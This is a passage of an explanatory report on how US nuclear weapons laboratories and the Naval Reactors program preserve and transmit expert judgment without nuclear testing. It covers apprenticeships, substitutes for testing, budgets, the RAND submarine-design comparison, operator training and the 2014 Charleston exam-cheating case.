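If a designer needs five years to become useful and ten to be fully trained, a laboratory should aim for at least five years of overlap between a veteran and a successor, preferably closer to ten. Two years is long enough for a course like TITANS but not for an apprenticeship. A long overlap is expensive because the laboratory pays two people for what may look like one job. Managers can reduce the cost by giving the successor useful work from the start and keeping the veteran on part-time for the last few years.

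The number of apprentices per veteran depends on how steadily the laboratory hires. Suppose it needs 50 designers, each of whom stays for 30 years and spends the first ten in training. It then has to hire one or two a year, and about 17 of the 50 are learning at any time. The other 33 can teach them, so each apprentice can have about two teachers, as the young physicist at Los Alamos did. If only 14 veterans remained, about as many as D'Agostino counted, each would need to teach more than one apprentice while doing a full-time job.

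A veteran can probably manage one or two apprentices, since they can work on the veteran's own problems. With five or six, the veteran would have to spend most of the time lecturing, and lectures mainly pass on what someone could have written down. Los Alamos had more than 1,000 graduate students working there in fiscal 2025, so a shortage of students is not its main constraint. A laboratory with few veterans should ask them to train future teachers, even if most recruits then have to learn secondhand.

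Teachers who never saw a nuclear test can still show an apprentice how to analyze old data, question a simulation and examine an aging part, because they do these things themselves. They can also repeat the veterans' stories. But they have never made a confident prediction about a whole weapon and watched a test contradict it. A senior designer at Los Alamos told McNamara that weapons design had never needed a professional examination like those for doctors and lawyers, because nuclear tests had shown whose judgment was good. The designer asked "who certifies the experts" now, and who would certify their replacements.

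Some veterans expected overconfidence to result. In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 of its leading current and retired staff to discuss the laboratory's future. One of them feared that some people would always be willing to certify an untested weapon, especially if they had designed it or wanted to please someone in Washington. Teachers who have never seen a test can reduce this danger by telling apprentices where each rule of thumb came from. A rule that veterans learned from failed tests deserves more trust than one based only on simulations, but an apprentice who hears both from the same respected teacher can't otherwise tell them apart.

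## Keeping weapons skills in use without nuclear tests

A designer who has learned judgment from a veteran can lose it without practice. Nuclear tests provided that practice until 1992, when Congress passed a nine-month moratorium. President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, and Congress created the stockpile stewardship program by the end of that year.

The laboratories needed a new way to find out whether aging warheads would still work, and people who could judge the results. The U.S. Code's *Stockpile stewardship program* addresses both needs. It requires the program to keep the stockpile safe, secure and reliable without underground tests, and to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, from design and manufacturing to certification. The provision dates from November 1993 and has long been codified at 50 U.S.C. 2521. In December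 2025 Congress enacted the same two aims in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces.

A laboratory can justify a project partly by what its staff will learn from it, even if no warhead in the stockpile needs the result. Supporters think this is prudent, while critics think it gives laboratories an excuse for almost any project.

### What took the place of tests

In a nuclear test, designers predicted how a whole weapon would behave, a crew in Nevada detonated it, and they used instrument readings to check the predictions. The laboratories now divide that work among several activities, each of which keeps some skills in use and leaves others idle. GAO described these activities in a July 2026 report, and NNSA covers them in *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*.

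| Substitute | What staff do | Skills in use | Skills left idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Calculate on supercomputers how a warhead would explode | Writing codes, analyzing old test data, judging when to trust a result | Predicting a whole explosion and then seeing it happen |
| Laboratory experiments | Crush substitute metals with explosives, or heat tiny targets with lasers | Making predictions, building fast instruments, explaining surprises | Working with a complete nuclear device |
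| Subcritical experiments | Compress real plutonium underground, stopping short of a self-sustaining chain reaction | Handling plutonium, fieldwork in Nevada, getting a measurement right in one attempt | Measuring a nuclear explosion |
| Surveillance | Take warheads apart, test the components, fly dummy weapons that contain no nuclear material | Recognizing wear, understanding how materials age | Inventing a design |

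Weapons designers can no longer check their predictions with a full nuclear test, but they can still find errors through smaller experiments. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore fires lasers at a fuel capsule a few millimeters across, aiming to make it release more fusion energy than the lasers delivered. Simulations had suggested that the facility would achieve this within a few years of opening in 2009. It missed its 2012 deadline, and the designers spent another decade finding out what their codes had left out. In December 2022, GAO reports, 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, and by May 2025 the record was about 8.6 megajoules.

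The ten years of failure may have taught the designers as much about judgment as the success did. They had publicly made a confident prediction and then seen an experiment contradict it, as their predecessors had in Nevada. They probably learned more about the general limits of simulation codes than about any particular warhead, because a tiny capsule and a full-size weapon can fail in different ways.

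Surveillance has built up skill in studying how plutonium ages, which the Cold War laboratories hardly had. JASON (2026), a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed this research. Before 2010, tests of plutonium as old as that in the stockpile had shown no damage that would affect a weapon. Researchers have since begun to observe some effects of aging, and in 2021 NNSA started a ten-year program to study them.

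### Refurbishing warheads and designing new ones

Experiments keep scientists in practice, but engineers and factory staff need something to build. For most of the past three decades, they have worked on life-extension programs. Engineers decide whether to reuse, refurbish or replace each component of an old warhead, and the plants then make the new parts. The designers of the nuclear components have less to do, and mostly have to show that other people's changes did not harm the warhead.

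Continuous production seems to make the next job faster. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, told Congress in April 2026 that the agency had finished the first B61-13 bomb in May 2025, almost a year early (Williams 2026). The B61-13 is a variant of the B61-12, which the plants had only just stopped making, so NNSA could use the same production capabilities. A team that had last made a similar bomb 20 years earlier would probably not have finished ahead of schedule. NNSA expected to complete the B61-13 program for about $100 million, compared with a planning estimate of about $28 billion for the W93, a new warhead, though most of that difference comes from the size of the job.

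Some production skills lapsed for 20 years. NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (November 2026) announced that the agency could again produce a specialized weapons material, apparently an alloy made at Y-12.

The Reliable Replacement Warhead program would have given designers much fuller practice. Starting in 2005, teams from Livermore and Los Alamos competed to design a warhead that would be easier to make and maintain than older warheads and that the laboratories could certify without a nuclear test. NNSA chose Livermore's design in March 2007. Congress refused to fund its development for fiscal 2008, and the Obama administration ended the program in 2009.

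For about two years, the two teams had to choose materials, trade requirements against each other and defend their choices against a rival. Few designers had done any of this since 1992. But the program stopped before any plant had built the warhead, so the designers never found out which of their ideas were impractical to manufacture. The process for making Fogbank had already failed in the factory despite looking well understood on paper.

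In 2015 Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program to make design practice permanent. Under *Chapter 602* of the U.S. Code, NNSA must "continually exercise" all the capabilities needed to conceive, design, certify, produce and deploy nuclear weapons. One objective is to pass knowledge and direct experience from one generation of designers and engineers to the next. Staff can build and fly prototypes and plan how they would certify them without a nuclear test. They can also build prototypes of foreign weapons, if the intelligence agencies need them, and test them without a nuclear yield.

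Sandia's engineers had no such permission in 1998, when critics stopped their plan to flight-test a bomb guidance system as design practice. Congress still controls the step from practice to production, because the energy secretary must specifically request money before taking a new weapon beyond its early study phases. This is a sensible place for the limit, since designers can practice the early decisions without committing the country to a weapon. But they get less practice with the compromises needed later, when a factory can't hold a tolerance or the Air Force changes its plans for the missile.

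Designers now have programs that go all the way to production. The W87-1 warhead, designed at Livermore, will replace the W78 and go on the Air Force's new Sentinel missile. The W93, designed at Los Alamos, is for the Navy's submarines. NNSA says new warheads need no nuclear test because they draw on decades of knowledge from past tests and simulation. The designers will have to stay fairly close to designs that worked in past tests in Nevada. They will learn whether the plants can build their designs, but not whether the warheads would explode as predicted.

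By law, changes to the stockpile should also develop future generations of design, certification and production expertise. The Department of Energy plans seven simultaneous warhead programs in fiscal 2027, so the laboratories no longer lack practice. They may now have too much work, because experienced staff with delivery deadlines have less time to train new staff.

### How long would it take to test again?

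Test readiness is the time NNSA would need to carry out an underground nuclear test after a president ordered one. It is one of the few published numbers that reflect a lapsed skill. In its stewardship plan for fiscal 2018, NNSA gave three estimates:

- 6 to 10 months for a simple test, with waivers from some of the usual rules
- 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented test of an existing type of weapon
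- 60 months for a test to develop a new capability

In the testing era, the country usually carried out several tests a year, although a complicated test could take years to prepare. The estimates also show that skill in designing test instruments has lapsed furthest. A simple test would show little more than whether the weapon exploded. To learn why it performed as it did, the laboratories would need instruments that survive just long enough to send back their data, and physicists who know how to design them. McNamara saw these physicists losing status at Los Alamos around 2000.

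Some of the work done by nuclear test crews continues on a smaller scale. Subcritical experiments need crews who can work underground in Nevada and capture data in a single attempt. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada site and recorded the result with seismometers, electromagnetic sensors and gas samplers. According to NNSA (2026), the purpose was to improve detection of other countries' nuclear tests, but the staff also practiced fieldwork that a US nuclear test would need.

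Test readiness is an estimate that nobody has checked by preparing a test. It could stay at 24 months while the people it depends on retire. Congress seems to have recognized this problem, because the U.S. Code requires NNSA to list the skills essential for a test and assess the state of each, as well as estimate the time needed to prepare one. A count of how many employees have personally done each task, and when they last did it, would be harder to inflate with optimistic assumptions.

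### Testing policy in late 2026

The United States has not resumed nuclear explosive testing, but its officials now talk openly about doing so. On 29 October 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" and that the process would begin immediately (Deep Cuts, *Preserving the Test Moratorium*, 2026). He did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of missiles and other equipment, which the country already conducts.

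Officials later made clear that explosions were a possibility:

- **February 2026.** Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, accused China of secret nuclear tests and of preparing for some with yields in the hundreds of tons of explosive (TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*). Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary, said that the United States would return to testing but not to huge explosions in the atmosphere, according to SpaceWar.
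- **March 2026.** DiNanno told senators that the government had made no decision on what a testing program would look like, and did not rule out full-scale underground tests (Republic World (2026)).
- **August 2026.** Yeaw argued that the suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume explosive testing, Salem (2026), in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, reported.

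NNSA treats a Chinese nuclear test in June 2020 as established, but Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, replied in an October speech that nobody had independently confirmed it and that data from the international monitoring system were inconclusive (*The CTBT at 30*, Arms Control Association, 2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that American officials were pressing that same month for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Such visits might settle some of these arguments.

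American law would probably not stop a test. The U.S. Code bans underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", which lifts the ban. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested six times since 2006. The United States has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but not ratified it. In July 2026 GAO still described the country as observing its moratorium, but a president can drop that policy unless Congress withholds the money.

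A return to testing would give some designers the experience their teachers had, but perhaps not much of it. If "equal basis" means very small explosions like those the United States alleges, a test would exercise the Nevada crews and the instrument designers more than the people who predict how a complete warhead behaves. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that other countries would test too and get a chance to catch up. The United States carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, so it already has more data than any other country, and renewed testing could easily shrink its lead in expertise.

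### Money, staff and an unfinished plan

The stewardship program is growing fast. NNSA requested $27.44 billion for its weapons work in fiscal 2027, 35 percent more than the $20.38 billion it received in regular appropriations for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). House appropriators have proposed much less for the agency than it requested.

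| Part of the weapons budget | Fiscal 2026, billions | Fiscal 2027 request, billions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modernizing production | $5.33 | $8.79 | +65% |
| Maintaining and refurbishing warheads | $5.91 | $6.46 | +9% |
| Research, technology and engineering | $3.31 | $4.57 | +38% |
| Academic programs | $0.10 | none | −100% |

Production gets almost half of the increase. The research budget, which funds the simulations and experiments, would stay at about a sixth of the total. Williams told Congress in April that NNSA would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" but would focus on producing weapons. More production may help restore the skills that lapsed at Y-12. The reason for ending NNSA's academic programs, which support university research and help train its future staff, is less clear when the agency has so much work. These programs are among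 the cheapest items in the budget, and a Senate committee has voted to authorize more for them than NNSA requested.

Contractors employ nearly all the people who do this work. In July 2026, GAO put the number of contractor employees at about 59,000, across eight sites. A year earlier, the Department of Energy (2025) counted about 65,500, mostly at the same sites, so the difference may reflect who was counted rather than job losses. Under the 2027 budget request, 1,992 federal staff would supervise the contractors' employees. After its earlier losses, the agency plans to hire about 100 federal employees, according to *NNSA Williams* (Salem, 2026).

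The total of 59,000 includes guards, machinists and accountants, so it doesn't show how many people can design a warhead. The law also requires NNSA to report, in a detailed plan every two years, how many scientists, engineers and technicians are needed in each discipline, and any shortages. GAO still relied on the September 2024 plan, NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024), for its 2026 report.

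GAO examined a separate, internal plan from July 2024 for the next 20 years of weapons science. In it, NNSA ranked 46 investments in laboratories and equipment by importance and urgency, and rated 33 as highly important. Among the existing facilities, the National Ignition Facility is nearly 20 years old, and Sandia's Z machine, which recreates extreme conditions with huge electrical pulses, is nearly 30. Staff can't practice experimental skills on a machine that is out of service.

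New facilities are late as well. Two of the projects for subcritical experiments in Nevada have slipped badly:

| Project | Estimate in 2023 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine to X-ray plutonium as it implodes | $1.8 billion, finished in 2030 | $2.2 billion, finished in 2033 |
| Test bed for measuring nuclear reactions | $50–126 million, finished in 2026 | $233 million, finished in 2030 |

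A physicist who joined at 30 in 2023, expecting to use the X-ray machine at 37, will now be 40.

The plan was supposed to cover staff as well as buildings, but NNSA never finished the staffing part. It asked the sites how much extra money they would need for scientific staff, and they answered $1.2 billion a year for 20 years, or $24 billion in total. That was more than the agency had expected to spend on staff, equipment and facilities combined. Officials considered the figures unreliable, and they had some reason to, because the laboratories had interpreted the question differently. At Sandia and Livermore, for example, the separate category of "programmatic" needs could also include staff.

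NNSA then left the workforce out of the plan instead of asking again. It had a deadline for the list of buildings. After GAO objected, NNSA promised a full analysis by December 2027, more than three years after the original plan. This reversed the IAEA's method, in which managers start with goals and competences. An agency that plans the buildings first may well have too few people to interpret the results from a $2 billion machine.

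### Has the expertise survived?

Miller and other defenders of stewardship argue that it has deepened expertise, and the evidence supports them for some skills. Scientists now know things about plutonium and fusion that their predecessors did not, and in their fusion work they corrected their own codes. The laboratories have also kept the stockpile in service for 34 years without concluding that they needed a test, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because that assessment came from the same people who might have lost their judgment.

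Critics of the reliance on simulation object that designers adjusted their codes to match old tests, so a code is most trustworthy for a weapon that closely resembles one tested in Nevada. Each refurbishment replaces parts, and after several rounds a warhead may differ from the tested version in dozens of small ways. Each change may be harmless by itself, but nobody has tested them all together.

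The laboratories try to measure the danger by comparing two quantities:

confidence ratio = margin ÷ uncertainty

The margin is the difference between a component's expected performance and the minimum the weapon needs to work. Suppose the first stage of a warhead must release at least 8 units of energy to set off the second, and a simulation predicts 10, so the margin is 2 units. If designers believe the prediction could be wrong by 1 unit, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2 and they can be fairly comfortable. If the prediction could really be wrong by 3 units, the ratio is about 0.7 and the weapon might fail.

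This is a good discipline because it forces people to write down how wrong they might be. But they estimate the uncertainty themselves, and an overconfident team will make it too small, as the ignition designers probably would have before 2012. A laboratory can check for this by recording the uncertainty that designers claim before each subcritical or laser experiment and counting how often the result falls outside it. If they claim to be right nine times in ten and are right six times, the laboratory should widen its uncertainty estimates for warheads too.

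Other critics accept that the laboratories are competent but question why they need so much. Advocates of a "curatorship" approach would only inspect the existing weapons and replace worn parts with close copies, which would take fewer designers and no new warheads. They can now cite the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (August 2026), which argues that JASON's findings cast doubt on the urgent need for new plutonium cores. NNSA wants to be able to make 80 cores a year as close to 2030 as possible, and a House committee has approved a bill that would raise the goal to at least 180 by 2050.

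These critics are right that the program goes well beyond maintenance. Signs of aging in some plutonium samples are a good reason to keep studying the metal, but they don't by themselves justify making 80 new cores a year. Much of the demand for cores comes from the decision to build new warheads. A Senate committee's bill would authorize up to two more new or modified weapons.

Curatorship depends on close copies, which are hard to make, as Y-12 found with Fogbank. When a copy differs slightly, someone with a designer's understanding has to decide whether the difference matters. A country that wanted only to maintain its weapons would therefore still need some designers, though surely not as many as seven warhead programs require.

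### How many designers to keep: the submarine comparison

Nobody has published a convincing number for weapons designers. Submarine builders have faced a similar problem. In *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), John Schank and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied what would happen when work on the Virginia class of attack submarines wound down and shipyards had no new submarine to design.

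RAND compared paying more submarine designers than current work required with letting the design teams shrink and rebuilding them later. It recommended that the Navy seriously consider avoiding the gap in design work by starting the next class early, by 2009, and stretching its design over 20 years. If that proved too risky, the Navy should consider paying to keep surplus designers at the shipyards. RAND also suggested spending $30 million to $35 million a year to preserve submarine design skills at one of the Navy's own engineering centers.

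A workforce can be rebuilt faster if more of its trained people are kept through a gap in work. Suppose a new submarine needs 900 trained designers, training takes five years, and each trained designer can teach two newcomers at a time. A shipyard that kept 300 designers through the gap can have 900 after five years, while one that kept 100 needs ten. If a designer costs $200,000 a year, keeping the extra 200 through a ten-year gap costs $400 million, and the shipyard is ready five years sooner. On the same assumptions, a weapons laboratory that wanted 50 designers within five years would have to keep about 17. The calculation ignores retirements, so the number of designers to keep would be higher in practice.

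Whether the people who stay remain good at their jobs depends on the work they do between new designs. RAND urged the Navy to check whether gradually improving an existing submarine, or designing one that would not be built, could substitute for work on a new design. In nuclear weapons work, life-extension programs resemble the gradual improvements, and the Reliable Replacement Warhead ended up as a design that was never built.

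Britain let its submarine design skills lapse, which led to delays and extra costs on its next class of submarines. After designing the Vanguard class, which carries its nuclear missiles, Britain did little design work for years before ordering the first three Astute-class attack submarines in 1997. The shipyard had lost experienced designers, and the Ministry of Defence had cut staff who could have spotted problems early. By 2003 the project was in such difficulty that the ministry agreed to put in about £430 million more and the builder, BAE Systems, £250 million. BAE also brought in experienced designers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. In 2009 the BBC reported that the program was 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, over budget.

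Lost skill explains only part of the overrun. RAND's later study, *Lessons from the United Kingdom's Astute Submarine Program* (2011), also criticized the way the ministry had handed responsibility to a contractor with little experience of running such a project. The shipyard was also learning new design software. But even a third of the overrun would have been £450 million, enough to pay several hundred designers for a decade. Britain could also borrow experts from an ally that had kept its own designers at work. A weapons laboratory could do this only to a very limited extent because of its secrets.

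## How the US Navy's reactor program trains its own experts

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, commonly called Naval Reactors, runs almost a hundred reactors, so it has less need than the weapons laboratories to find substitutes for practice. It takes young people with no nuclear experience, trains them on working reactors, and later brings some of them back to teach.

### Rickover's organization

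After the Second World War, the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and several colleagues to the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn how reactors worked. Physicists understood the theory, but nobody had built a reactor that could drive a ship. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's handbook (2025) dates the program's founding to 4 August 1948, when the Navy put Rickover in charge of a new Nuclear Power Branch. Rickover also held a post at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled nuclear technology, so he could direct the work in both organizations. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955.

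*Nautilus* had a reactor cooled by pressurized water. A second submarine, *Seawolf*, followed in 1957 with a reactor cooled by liquid metal. After trying both, the Navy preferred the water-cooled type and has used it in every nuclear warship since.

Rickover ran the program for more than 33 years. On 1 February 1982, President Reagan signed an executive order that kept the arrangement for Rickover's successors. Under the order, one person directs the program in both the Navy and the Energy Department (Reagan Library, 1982). The director must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion, needs the president's approval and serves for eight years, unless both departments agree to change the term. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), added by Congress last December, keeps the order in force until another law changes it. The director also has direct access to the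 energy secretary. An eight-year term gives a director time to hire an engineer, see that engineer through five years of training and judge the result.

One organization designs the reactors and trains their operators, so when crews on several ships make the same mistake, it can change the training, the procedure or the design of the next reactor.

### An officer's training

Suppose Elena, a 22-year-old physics graduate, wants to serve on a submarine. At least two senior engineers interview her, and then the director does so personally and decides whether to accept her. The current director still interviews hundreds of officer candidates, according to Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*. Elena then goes through these stages:

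| Stage | Length | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Power School, South Carolina | 24 weeks | Graduate-level courses in reactor physics, thermodynamics and electrical engineering |
| Training on an operating reactor, South Carolina or New York | 24 weeks | Run the plant under supervision, practice emergencies and qualify as an operator |
| First ship | Two to three years | Qualify again, from the beginning, on that ship's plant |
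| Engineer's examination | One comprehensive examination | Satisfy headquarters that she can be a ship's engineering officer |
| Command course | Before she commands a nuclear ship | Complete advanced training in plant operation at headquarters |

Enlisted sailors, who do most of the hands-on work, first take a preparatory course. They then spend the same 48 weeks in the classroom and on a reactor, though their classes are at a first-year college level. Rickover insisted that operators understand why they do something as well as what to do. An operator who knows only the procedure has little guidance when a fault doesn't match any case in the manual.

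NASA (2003), in a report prepared with the Navy's help, found that reactor operators had to requalify every two years by written examination, and sometimes by an oral one as well. Most ships also gave their operators written tests at least once a month. Every year a board of four to seven people, including one or two former commanding officers, came aboard for two or three days. They examined the whole engineering department, interviewed some of its members and watched the crew deal with simulated emergencies. A ship's captain, second-in-command and engineer were exempt from the requalification examination, but they taught many of the training sessions.

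In 2003 the schools were training about 3,000 students a year. About 107,000 people had qualified as operators between the program's start and then, and the total reached about 158,000 by the end of 2024, an increase of roughly 2,400 a year. Some of the difference between 3,000 students and 2,400 new operators may be due to people failing, but it is not a reliable failure rate because the intake may have changed and the two totals may count slightly different groups.

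### A headquarters engineer's training

About 300 engineers at the program's headquarters in Washington made all the major technical decisions in 2003. Three senior staff, and then the director, interview engineering graduates who apply to work there. Recruits commit to five years, take a short introductory course and then spend six months at a full-time reactor engineering school at Bettis, one of the program's two main laboratories. Even managers in support jobs, such as the head of public communications, have technical training.

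Sam learns most of his judgment by writing letters. Nobody may make a technical decision by email. Suppose Sam is responsible for valves and a laboratory recommends a new type. The laboratory must reach its recommendation without first finding out what headquarters wants to hear. Sam asks other specialists for comments, writes the reply and sends it to them for agreement. The director gets a pink copy at the same time and can put the letter on hold. If a reviewer objects and cannot settle the matter with Sam, the reviewer writes a dissent and the director decides.

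Young weapons designers once had a similar experience when they took their ideas to senior colleagues for criticism, but Sam's version leaves a written record. The program also encourages engineers to write "Why?" documents, which give the reasons for technical decisions. A successor who finds one in twenty years will know what Sam was worried about, information that was often missing from the old drawings at Sandia.

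After five years, the program assesses Sam's group and offers the best of them the choice of staying as naval officers or becoming civil servants. Some later run field offices at shipyards and laboratories, then return to headquarters for the most senior jobs. Rickover said of responsibility, "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." The program expects engineers to treat the problems they solve as theirs for the rest of their careers, which gives them a good reason to choose a valve carefully if they expect to be there when it wears out.

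### Why the program rarely runs out of teachers

Sailors who finish their first tour at sea can return to the schools as instructors, but only a small share need to. If each instructor trained ten people a year and stayed for three years, the schools would need 240 instructors to qualify 2,400 operators a year. They would need 80 new instructors each year, or one in 30 of the people they train. Weapons laboratories have too few people left who worked on nuclear tests to be this selective about who teaches.

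Students use simulators, but all of them must also qualify on a real reactor before they go to sea. The program trains them on reactors aboard ships moored permanently in Charleston, South Carolina, and on a land-based reactor in New York state. These reactors are expensive. According to the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, running and maintaining the New York reactor, which also tests new equipment, would cost $92 million in fiscal 2027. Training there resumed only recently, after a refueling overhaul that took several years.

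The program's two main laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, work only on naval reactors and employ nearly 8,000 people. In 2003 the program kept a list of more than two dozen specialized processes, such as brazing and heat treatment, with an expert for each. These experts advised every site and mentored younger staff. The list is a simple version of the IAEA's competence matrix and makes clear who is supposed to pass on each skill.

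Crews also learn from small faults. They have to report any departure from normal operation, including mistakes in training, and suggest how to prevent a repeat. Headquarters engineers review the reports and send them to other sites. In 1991, GAO auditors examined over 1,700 of about 12,000 reports from the program's land-based reactors and found that most concerned trivial matters such as blown fuses and loose wires. Future commanding officers hear one lecture on megacuries of radioactivity and another on picocuries, amounts a billion billion times smaller, to teach them that small problems grow if nobody deals with them. The program almost never has a serious problem, but the reports give engineers a steady supply of real, smaller ones to think about.

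### Designers get less practice than operators

Reactor designers, unlike operators, do not use their skills every day. The next new propulsion plant design, for a future attack submarine, comes 22 years after design work began on the plant for the new Columbia class of missile submarines. The Department of Energy calls this the longest such gap in the program's history and warns that skills such as designing a reactor core would be difficult to rebuild if lost.

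To keep its designers in practice, the program plans to put some of the future submarine's technology into a later group of Virginia-class submarines. RAND had asked the Navy to look into this kind of gradual improvement. Designers will have to solve real problems and will see the results at sea, but they may not get much practice in balancing the requirements of a whole new plant. The program has asked for $96.6 million in fiscal 2027 for technology and design skills for the future submarine, up from $67.5 million in 2026.

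The program has apparently regained, without much trouble, its ability to refuel Los Angeles-class submarines. It recently refueled two, *Cheyenne* and *Hampton*, after nearly 15 years without refueling any, using reactor cores that had been in storage for decades. Houston credits several generations of staff working together. That is plausible, since the Fogbank team had to manage with almost none of the original staff. But Houston was asking Congress for money at the time and did not compare the cost or schedule with earlier refuelings. Submarine crews and shipyards will get less of this practice because the newer classes have cores designed to last as long as the ship.

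Operators can lose practice too when the shipyards fall behind. GAO describes attack submarines stuck at the pier because they are no longer certified for normal operations and can't yet enter a shipyard for maintenance. Their crews can still study and run drills, but they can't gain experience running the plant at sea.

### What the safety record proves

By 2003 the program had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated that year's loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The program has since passed 7,600 reactor-years. Its ships have traveled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

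Even 7,600 reactor-years without an accident leave some uncertainty about the accident rate. If each reactor had a 1 in 2,500 chance of an accident each year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none over that period. With 97 reactors, that rate would mean an accident roughly every 26 years. The record therefore makes a much higher rate unlikely, but it can't show whether the true rate is far lower.

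It is also hard to know how much of the program's good record is due to training. The reactors are small and stable, and give operators time to respond to problems, so a less skilled crew might have done well with them too. Submarines can also be lost in other ways. The Navy lost two nuclear-powered submarines in the 1960s, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, and started a separate program to prevent flooding two months after it lost *Thresher*.

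NASA and the Navy began an exchange in August 2002 to compare their safety practices, paused it after *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003 and resumed it that April. In May, 15 senior NASA managers attended a three-hour seminar on NASA's 1986 *Challenger* accident. Naval Reactors had been giving the seminar to its own staff since 1996, and more than 5,000 people in the Navy's program had already taken it. NASA had no equivalent required course on safety decisions for its own project managers and their teams.

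NASA also noticed that Naval Reactors set requirements people could meet and enforced them strictly, whereas NASA itself set more ambitious ones, expected some projects to miss them and let managers sign waivers. A new engineer at Naval Reactors could learn what was safe by learning the requirements, but one at NASA would also have had to learn which waivers were reasonable, and that knowledge is mostly tacit.

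Investigators found that NASA had lost much of its own expertise before the accident. After it handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor in 1996, experienced engineers changed jobs, less experienced ones took over management posts, and the agency came to depend on the contractor for technical advice. Naval Reactors also relies on contractors to run its laboratories, but it kept enough engineers at headquarters to question their recommendations. Outsourcing alone therefore does not explain NASA's decline, which also involved giving up the people who could check the contractor's work.

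The investigators chose Naval Reactors as a model because of its good record, so their comparisons could not show that other organizations with the same habits would do as well. A senior Naval Reactors official helped to prepare and verify the exchange's description of the program, which makes it a dependable guide to how the system is meant to work, but the visitors saw little of how it works when people are tired or dishonest. GAO's review in the early 1990s was more thorough. Its auditors had free access to staff and records for 14 months and found no significant deficiencies in environmental, health and safety practices at the program's laboratories and sites.

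### The cheating ring at Charleston

In February 2014 a senior enlisted sailor in Charleston told superiors that colleagues were cheating on a written exam. Military Times' *Navy probing alleged cheating on nuke reactor work* (2014) reported that those colleagues were experienced sailors trying to qualify as instructors on a training reactor. The Navy at first suspected about 30 of the 150 people at the unit who were qualified to stand watch. By August it had implicated 78, according to CBS News' *Navy kicks out 34 for cheating on nuclear training tests*.

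Sailors in a cheating ring shared a file of old examinations and answer keys for at least seven years, sometimes by personal email, according to *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014). The file had probably gone missing between 2004 and 2006. The Navy expelled 34 of the sailors and put another ten under criminal investigation. Since the old answers remained useful for so long, the examiners must have been reusing questions or writing very similar ones.

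As of 2003, headquarters evaluated its training sites every two years. If it kept to that schedule, about three evaluations missed the cheating. Admiral John Richardson, then the director, thought the ring had survived partly because it never spread beyond one unit. In an interview carried by AccessWDUN, he also said there was never any question that the reactors were being operated safely. Supervisors who watched these sailors at work would probably have noticed gross incompetence. But the examination was one of the program's main checks on its instructors' competence, and it no longer worked for the sailors who cheated.

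In 2007 the Navy also found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's water chemistry and made up the entries. An inspector can check a false log against other records or a fresh measurement, but cheating with a stolen answer key is harder to detect because it produces a good exam paper. In Charleston, the program therefore depended on one person willing to report colleagues.

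### Recruitment, retention and bonuses

Houston told Congress in April 2026 that attracting qualified civilian and contract staff was "increasingly challenging" because other employers are competing for them. In fiscal 2025 the Energy Department's side of the program averaged 230 federal staff, 16 below the approved level of 246 that it hopes to reach in 2027. That shortage of about 7 percent is much milder than the losses at the NRC, but it still matters because the program takes five years to train each replacement.

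Sailors in the program can get entry bonuses and special duty pay, and they are usually promoted quickly. For the program's federal staff, the Energy Department has requested $59.7 million in salaries and benefits for 2027, about $243,000 per person, and $1.8 million in incentive awards, about $7,400 per person. The awards are only about 3 percent of the cost of employing someone, so they are unlikely to be why most engineers stay. Houston gives more weight to the mission and to what the program calls a "career-for-life model". The department also wants to triple the training budget for federal staff to $1.9 million, though part of the increase replaces money left over from earlier years.

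### Which parts other institutions could copy

Much of the system depends on conditions that a civilian regulator doesn't have. Naval Reactors controls places to practice across a whole fleet. It has used one main type of reactor for about 70 years, and some of its new submarines should serve for more than 40 years, so what someone learns at 22 will still be useful when they retire. The Navy can order an experienced operator to teach for three years, whereas a civilian agency has to persuade someone to apply. Congress has also funded the program steadily, although the Department of Energy says that the cost of replacing old buildings forced cuts to longer-term research over the past decade.

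Naval Reactors designs reactors, trains the people who run them and regulates their safety. The NRC and its advisory committee review new naval reactor designs, but the program has little other outside review of reactor safety. This arrangement has worked well so far, perhaps because the same small group has to live with the consequences. A civilian regulator should not copy it, because a regulator needs to be independent of the companies it inspects and would lose that independence if it also designed their plants.

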